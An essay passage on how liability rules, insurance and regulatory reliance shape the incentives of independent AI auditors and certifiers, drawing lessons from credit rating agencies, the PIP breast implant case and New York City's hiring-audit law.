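Under strict liability, a court doesn't need to decide what a competent auditor would have done, which helps in a young field. But even a careful auditor has to pay for flaws that no tool could have found. In the last row, a careful auditor's insurance costs twice its $2.5 million fee, so the fee would have to triple. Frontier developers could afford that, but strict liability would also give auditors more reason to fail sound models.

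A negligence rule is gentler on careful auditors and gives them a reason to follow professional standards. But they will follow those standards even if they are poor, since doing so protects them in court. An auditor might avoid a promising new tool because it would be harder to defend than the usual one.

Capping damages at a multiple of fees would make auditors less likely to refuse the work, but it would also remove most of the deterrent, as the third row shows. Any cap should exclude dishonesty, which both *Ultramares* and the California ruling treat more severely than carelessness. Brundage and colleagues recommend a related compromise that would legally protect auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practices, as long as this doesn't leave a gap in liability.

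*Ultramares* also suggests a more promising approach, which is to concentrate liability on facts the auditor can know. The accountants had certified as fact that the balance sheet matched Stern's accounts, and had given their opinion that it was a true picture of the company. Cardozo wrote that if they had claimed to know something that was false, they would be liable even if they believed it. An AI auditor could be strictly liable for false statements about which version of a model it tested, what access it had, which methods it used and which results it left out. A court could check these statements without knowing whether the model had a flaw, and the auditor couldn't escape this liability by failing more models or adding vague warnings.

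### What insurers could add

Insurers can give companies a reason to be careful before any harm occurs. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, point to cyber insurers, which lower premiums for companies with good security and refuse to cover some with poor security. An insurer that covered AI auditors could similarly look at how they work and charge careless ones more. But if it couldn't tell careful auditors from careless ones, it would charge both the same premium, and insurance would protect careless auditors from the cost of their mistakes.

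Insurers may be unwilling to cover AI auditors. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues urged governments to decide quickly whether to grant insurers' requests to exclude AI risks, and to require explicit insurance for those risks from developers of the frontier AI they buy. If an auditor's ordinary liability policy excluded claims about AI and the auditor had no separate cover, victims could collect only from its own assets.

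Tomei and colleagues give two reasons AI is hard to insure. Insurers can't easily see how vulnerable an opaque model is, though an audit of its internals might help. Many companies also build on the same few models, so one flaw could cause losses at all of them at once.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 hospitals, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million loss from AI. The expected total is $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, the total will rarely exceed $20 million. If all the hospitals use the same model and a flaw in it would affect them all at once, the insurer will usually pay nothing but has a 1% chance each year of owing $1 billion. It would need far more capital to cover the same expected loss. An auditor's own insurer has the same problem if the auditor passes several widely used models.

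An insurer could use an audit of a model's internals to set a developer's premium, but only if it knew how often the auditor passes flawed models. Suppose a flawed model has a 5% chance per year of causing a loss that uses up the developer's whole policy, and sound models cause no such losses. In the running example, a pass from the independent auditor lowers the chance of a flaw from 10% to 4.5%, which cuts the expected annual loss by about 0.28% of the amount insured. A $2.5 million audit would therefore pay for itself within a year only on policies above roughly $900 million. With the lenient auditor, the policy would have to exceed about $6 billion.

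## What happens when regulators rely on the certificate?

An insurer that uses an audit to set a premium wants an accurate verdict, whereas a company that needs one to satisfy a rule mostly wants it to be favourable. When regulators rely on a private certificate, it brings a legal benefit, such as permission to sell a product, a lower capital requirement or protection from lawsuits. If a pass saves a company $10 million, the company will pay up to $10 million for it, even if everybody knows that the certifier passes anything.

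### How large a benefit is too large?

*Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation* (Opp, Opp and Harris, 2013) models a rating agency whose ratings inform investors and also determine how regulators treat those investors. In this model, rules that favour highly rated securities always increase the number of high ratings. Such rules can make ratings more or less informative, but if they favour high ratings strongly enough, the agency stops investigating and inflates its ratings.

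A much simpler version with invented numbers shows why. Suppose developers offer 100 AI models a year, of which 10 have a serious flaw. A sound model is worth $5 million to its buyer, and a flawed one costs its buyer $60 million. An unexamined model is worth minus $1.5 million on average, so nobody will buy one. A single certifier can find every flaw by spending $2.5 million per model, and it can charge whatever a pass is worth. The government then adds a legal benefit for every certified model.

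| Legal benefit per certified model | Certifier's profit if it investigates | Certifier's profit if it passes everyone |
|---|---|---|
| None | $200 million | 0 |
| $10 million | $1,100 million | $850 million |
| $50 million | $4,700 million | $4,850 million |

With a benefit of $10 million, the certifier still does better by investigating. At $50 million, it does better by passing everyone, because it collects ten more fees and saves the cost of the audits. Buyers know that a tenth of the certified models have flaws, so they pay less for certified models, but the legal benefit more than makes up for the risk.

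In this example, the certifier investigates only if

legal benefit < loss from a flawed model − (cost of an audit / share of models with flaws)

The limit here is 60 − 2.5/0.1, or $35 million. If an audit cost $5 million, the limit would fall to $10 million. That is a problem for audits of model internals, which are expensive and look for flaws that may be rare.

A small benefit can even improve ratings, because it makes a closer look more profitable when that would let the agency pass some good issuers it would otherwise have failed. The example also leaves out reputation, fines and professional pride, so a real certifier might stay honest at a higher benefit than the example suggests, but a legislator choosing the benefit can't observe the limit.

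### The price of official recognition

It is usually hard to tell whether investors value a rating for its information or its legal status. The rating agency DBRS offered a chance to separate the two because it was already rating companies in February 2003, when the SEC made it the fourth agency whose ratings counted under investment rules.

Kisgen and Strahan (2010), in *Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?*, found that bond yields moved in the direction of DBRS's ratings after DBRS gained official approval. A rating one step higher cut a company's cost of debt by 0.39 percentage points, or $390,000 a year on $100 million of bonds. The ratings' new legal status seems a better explanation than approval persuading investors that DBRS was competent. If investors had simply come to trust DBRS more, its harsher ratings should have mattered as well, but the effect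 came mainly from companies that DBRS rated more favourably than its rivals did. The study shows that companies gained a new reason to want a favourable rating from DBRS, but not that DBRS lowered its standards.

### Replacing the ratings

After the financial crisis, American regulators began to remove ratings from their rules. The change for insurers shows what this can and can't fix.

Until 2009, the capital that an American insurer had to hold against any bond depended on the bond's credit rating. A life insurer with a B-rated bond on its books at $100 had to hold $10. When agencies downgraded mortgage securities en masse, this system would have quadrupled the capital that insurers needed for them in a single year, according to Becker, Opp and Saidi (2020), in *Regulatory Forbearance in the U.S. Insurance Industry*. The association of state insurance regulators instead stopped using ratings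 for these securities. It bought estimates of each security's expected loss from two investment firms, PIMCO for home mortgages and BlackRock for commercial ones. Roughly,

capital required = expected loss − amount the insurer has already written off

If PIMCO expected a security to lose 12% and the insurer had already written it down by 10%, the insurer needed capital of about 2%. An insurer that had written the security down by 12% needed almost none.

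This removed one conflict of interest, since the seller of a security no longer chose or paid whoever assessed it. But capital is supposed to cover losses that are worse than expected, and the new formula covered only expected losses. Becker and colleagues estimate that the formula reduced capital requirements by more than $18 billion. An earlier study, Becker and Opp's *Regulatory reform and risk-taking* (2013), put the 2012 requirement at $3.73 billion, compared with $19.36 billion under the old rules.

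Insurers responded by keeping risky securities. Securities rated below investment grade rose from 22% of their mortgage holdings in 2009 to 34% in 2015, while the share in their other bond holdings stayed at about 5%. Insurers were also more likely to sell a mortgage security if its expected loss was just above a threshold that required more capital, which suggests that the rule caused the difference. In *Rethinking the Use of Credit Ratings in Capital Regulations*, Hanley and Nikolova (2020) likewise found that the insurers with the most capital to save were more likely to buy low-rated mortgage securities.

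Preventing insurers from all selling their downgraded securities at once was a decent reason for the reform, since those sales would have pushed prices down further and increased losses. But as Becker and colleagues point out, preventing them didn't require lowering capital requirements for new purchases. Large life insurers gained the most, which is consistent with successful lobbying but doesn't prove it. Ratings still determine capital requirements for most other bonds, which is why private letter ratings are worth having.

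A government would face the same pressure if it replaced private AI certificates with tests it bought itself. Developers could no longer choose a lenient auditor, but they could lobby for a low pass mark.

### The certified breast implants

In the European Union, private organisations called notified bodies assess many medical devices before they go on sale. Governments designate these bodies, but manufacturers choose and pay them. One of them, the German company TÜV Rheinland, certified the breast implants of the French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), which was secretly filling implants with industrial-grade silicone. More than 400,000 women in 68 countries had received PIP implants before they came off the market in 2010, according to FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit*.

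Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015) reports that TÜV maintained its job was to inspect the manufacturing process, not the implants themselves. Few patients would have understood the certificate that way. TÜV also called the fraud undetectable. Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019) describes a 2018 ruling in which France's highest court disagreed. The court held that TÜV was at fault for not reviewing PIP's records, which might have shown that PIP bought far too little of the approved gel for the number of implants it sold.

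Courts have never settled what the certificate promised, so the same inspections could be judged adequate in one country and negligent in another. The EU's top court ruled in 2017 that notified bodies have no general duty to examine devices or business records, but must act on signs of a problem. Taylor Wessing (2017) notes that the ruling left liability to national courts, which apply different rules. In one French case, a court awarded each woman about $3,300 in 2013, and an appeal court reversed the award two years later. After a 2018 ruling, French appeal courts reached conflicting decisions. TÜV Rheinland reports in *PIP breast implants* that more than 240 decisions in Germany were in its favor.

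An AI developer could imitate PIP by showing its auditor one model and selling another. The auditor can catch this without interpretability by recording a digital fingerprint of the weights it examined and later comparing it with the fingerprint of the weights on the developer's servers. Any law that gives a certificate legal effect should require that comparison and a plain statement of what the auditor did not examine.

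### New York's missing audits

New York City has relied on private audits of AI since July 2023. Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for race and sex bias within the past year. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.8. Under a rule of thumb in American discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests bias. The law sets no pass mark, but the employer must publish the results.

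For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give to applicants. The other employers may not have broken the law, because each employer decides whether its tool is covered. For example, a tool may fall outside the law if the employer gives another criterion more weight than the tool. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

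The published results looked excellent, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market, possibly most, fall below that line. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Dye's theory of disclosure predicts this when readers can't tell an employer with a bad result from one that never needed an audit. Employers also had a financial reason not to publish, since the fine is at most $547,500 a year and a bad ratio could help someone win much more in a discrimination case.

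Even the published audits can mislead. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024, which covered only about 2% of the Fortune 500. They found that missing data on applicants' race and sex could often hide a ratio below 0.8. In the example above, if another 20 women had applied without stating their sex and the tool had rejected them all, the true ratio would be 0.67.

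The city's enforcement did little to help. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review that the state comptroller published in December 2025. City officials checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Three-quarters of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the right department. The city agreed to most of the recommended changes. By November 2026, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) warned companies to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department in general.

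The law created a market for audits but left decisions about scope and publication to the employers. Those decisions were enough to make the public record nearly useless, even if every auditor was honest.

### What AI laws require of outside assessors

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, but not to use outside evaluators. Developers that sign a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 agree to bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they search for an evaluator and can't find one. The second exception could matter a lot for evaluations of model internals, because so few people are qualified to do them. Following the code helps a developer show that it has complied with the Act, but the law gives no separate benefit for a favourable verdict from the evaluator.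 Since August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to evaluate these models itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and to demand access for those experts.

The Act has separate rules for high-risk uses of AI. For most of these, including hiring, the company that supplies the system may do the assessment itself. Notified bodies have a role where AI is part of a product they already assess, such as a medical device. Amendments in 2026 postponed the main high-risk rules until December 2027 at the earliest.

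California's law on frontier models, in force since January 2026, mostly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework that covers how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must summarise how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators can apparently comply by reporting that. New York's RAISE Act takes a broadly similar approach. Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists it as enacted, along with a companion act on developers' transparency.

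These frontier rules create some demand for assessors, as does the White House Accord, but they don't make a pass valuable in itself, so the temptation that Opp and colleagues model is still small. The main risk is that developers will hire an assessor, disclose that they did, and tell readers little else.

### Should certified developers get legal protection?

Several American proposals would add a much larger reward. Under these plans, a government would license private "independent verification organisations" to certify AI developers or their models. As Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) described the arrangement that year, a company would volunteer for certification to a heightened standard of care and in return get protection from some kinds of liability.

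The best-known proposal is California's SB 813. According to BillTrack50's summary, an early version gave certified developers a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, meaning that a court would assume the developer had been careful unless the injured person proved otherwise. The bill's backers later said they would change the type of legal protection. The legislature passed a revised version on 30 August 2026 and sent it to Governor Gavin Newsom, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*. Under this version, the state would decide which organisations qualify as verifiers, and Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, gives 2028 as the target date. Stan also reports that OpenAI paid for the computing credits METR used in its inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. Licensing verifiers wouldn't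 by itself change that kind of financial dependence.

Other legislatures have not gone as far. Virginia ordered a study, Connecticut passed a voluntary pilot, and legislators in Ohio and Minnesota introduced bills to license verifiers. In July 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that would create a competitive market of verifiers for frontier models.

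In *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored SB 813, argues that governments can't keep up with the technology and companies shouldn't grade their own work, so the government should set the outcomes and let expert verifiers compete to check them. Supporters of a legal reward can add that there won't be enough demand for audits without one. A developer that volunteers for a deep audit pays for it, exposes its secrets and risks an embarrassing result, while rivals that refuse lose nothing. Auditors won't invest in tools and staff without customers.

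New York's experience gives this argument some support. Wright and colleagues note that employers had no legal protection if they published an unfavorable audit, so publishing an honest one could be riskier than publishing nothing. But OpenAI signed its four agreements without any legal protection, although the Hugging Face attack had put it under unusual pressure. Demand for candid public verdicts seems the least likely to form on its own.

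However, a liability shield could easily be large enough to corrupt the certifier. Suppose a developer expects to pay $100 million in damages over a model's life. A certificate that cut this by a tenth would be worth $10 million, and one that halved it $50 million. In the earlier table, the certifier investigated when the benefit was $10 million and passed everyone when it was $50 million. The danger is greater than in the table, because a shield is worth most to a developer that knows its model has a flaw. That developer would pay the most for a pass, and competing verifiers would all want its business.

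The shield would also make it harder to find out which verifiers were careless, because lawsuits expose internal documents and fewer people will sue if they start with a presumption against them. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that badly designed assessment could protect AI companies more than people. That warning seems to apply to a broad shield based on today's tools.

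### Smaller amounts of legal weight

Legislators can give certificates a legal role without making them a defence in court. The mildest option is a duty to disclose. A developer would have to register every audit before it starts and publish the verdict, whatever it was. An auditor would then have less to gain from passing a flawed model, because the developer meets its legal duty whether the model passes or fails. Local Law 144 imposed a duty of this kind and still failed, so the regulator should decide which models are covered and keep the reports in one public register, and the fine for hiding a bad report should exceed the cost of publishing it.

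A narrow legal protection could help by preventing plaintiffs from using a published audit as evidence against the developer, while leaving them free to sue over any harm and prove their case by other means. This would reward developers for publishing an audit rather than for passing it. However, victims would lose useful evidence, and a developer that ignored a clear warning shouldn't get the protection.

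A regulator that does want to reward a pass could require passes from two auditors. In the running example, a model that passes one independent auditor has a 4.5% chance of a flaw. A second pass lowers that to about 1.9% if the auditors' errors are unrelated, or about 3.3% if they share the blind spot from the earlier example. But 88 of the 900 sound models would miss out on the benefit, compared with 45 under one auditor. The regulator would also have to choose at least the second auditor, or developers could pick two lenient ones.

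The most promising condition is that an auditor's certificates count only while it keeps passing blind proficiency tests. In the table, a benefit of $50 million lets the certifier earn an additional $150 million a year by passing everyone. If failing the tests would cost it a year of honest business, worth $4,700 million, a 4% chance of failing would be enough to deter it. A larger benefit increases the temptation, but it also makes recognition more valuable. With these numbers, a chance of about 11% would be enough however large the benefit. Competition would weaken this deterrent by lowering the profit an honest auditor could lose.

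The rule would be hard to enforce against an important auditor. Suppose one firm had certified half of the frontier models in use and then failed its tests. Withdrawing recognition at once would remove the legal benefit from all of those models, including the sound ones, and the developers would lobby for an exception. Insurance regulators relaxed their capital rules in a similar situation, when mass downgrades made the old rules expensive for insurers. A law could automatically suspend the auditor's right to issue new certificates and give its existing clients a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, to get another audit.
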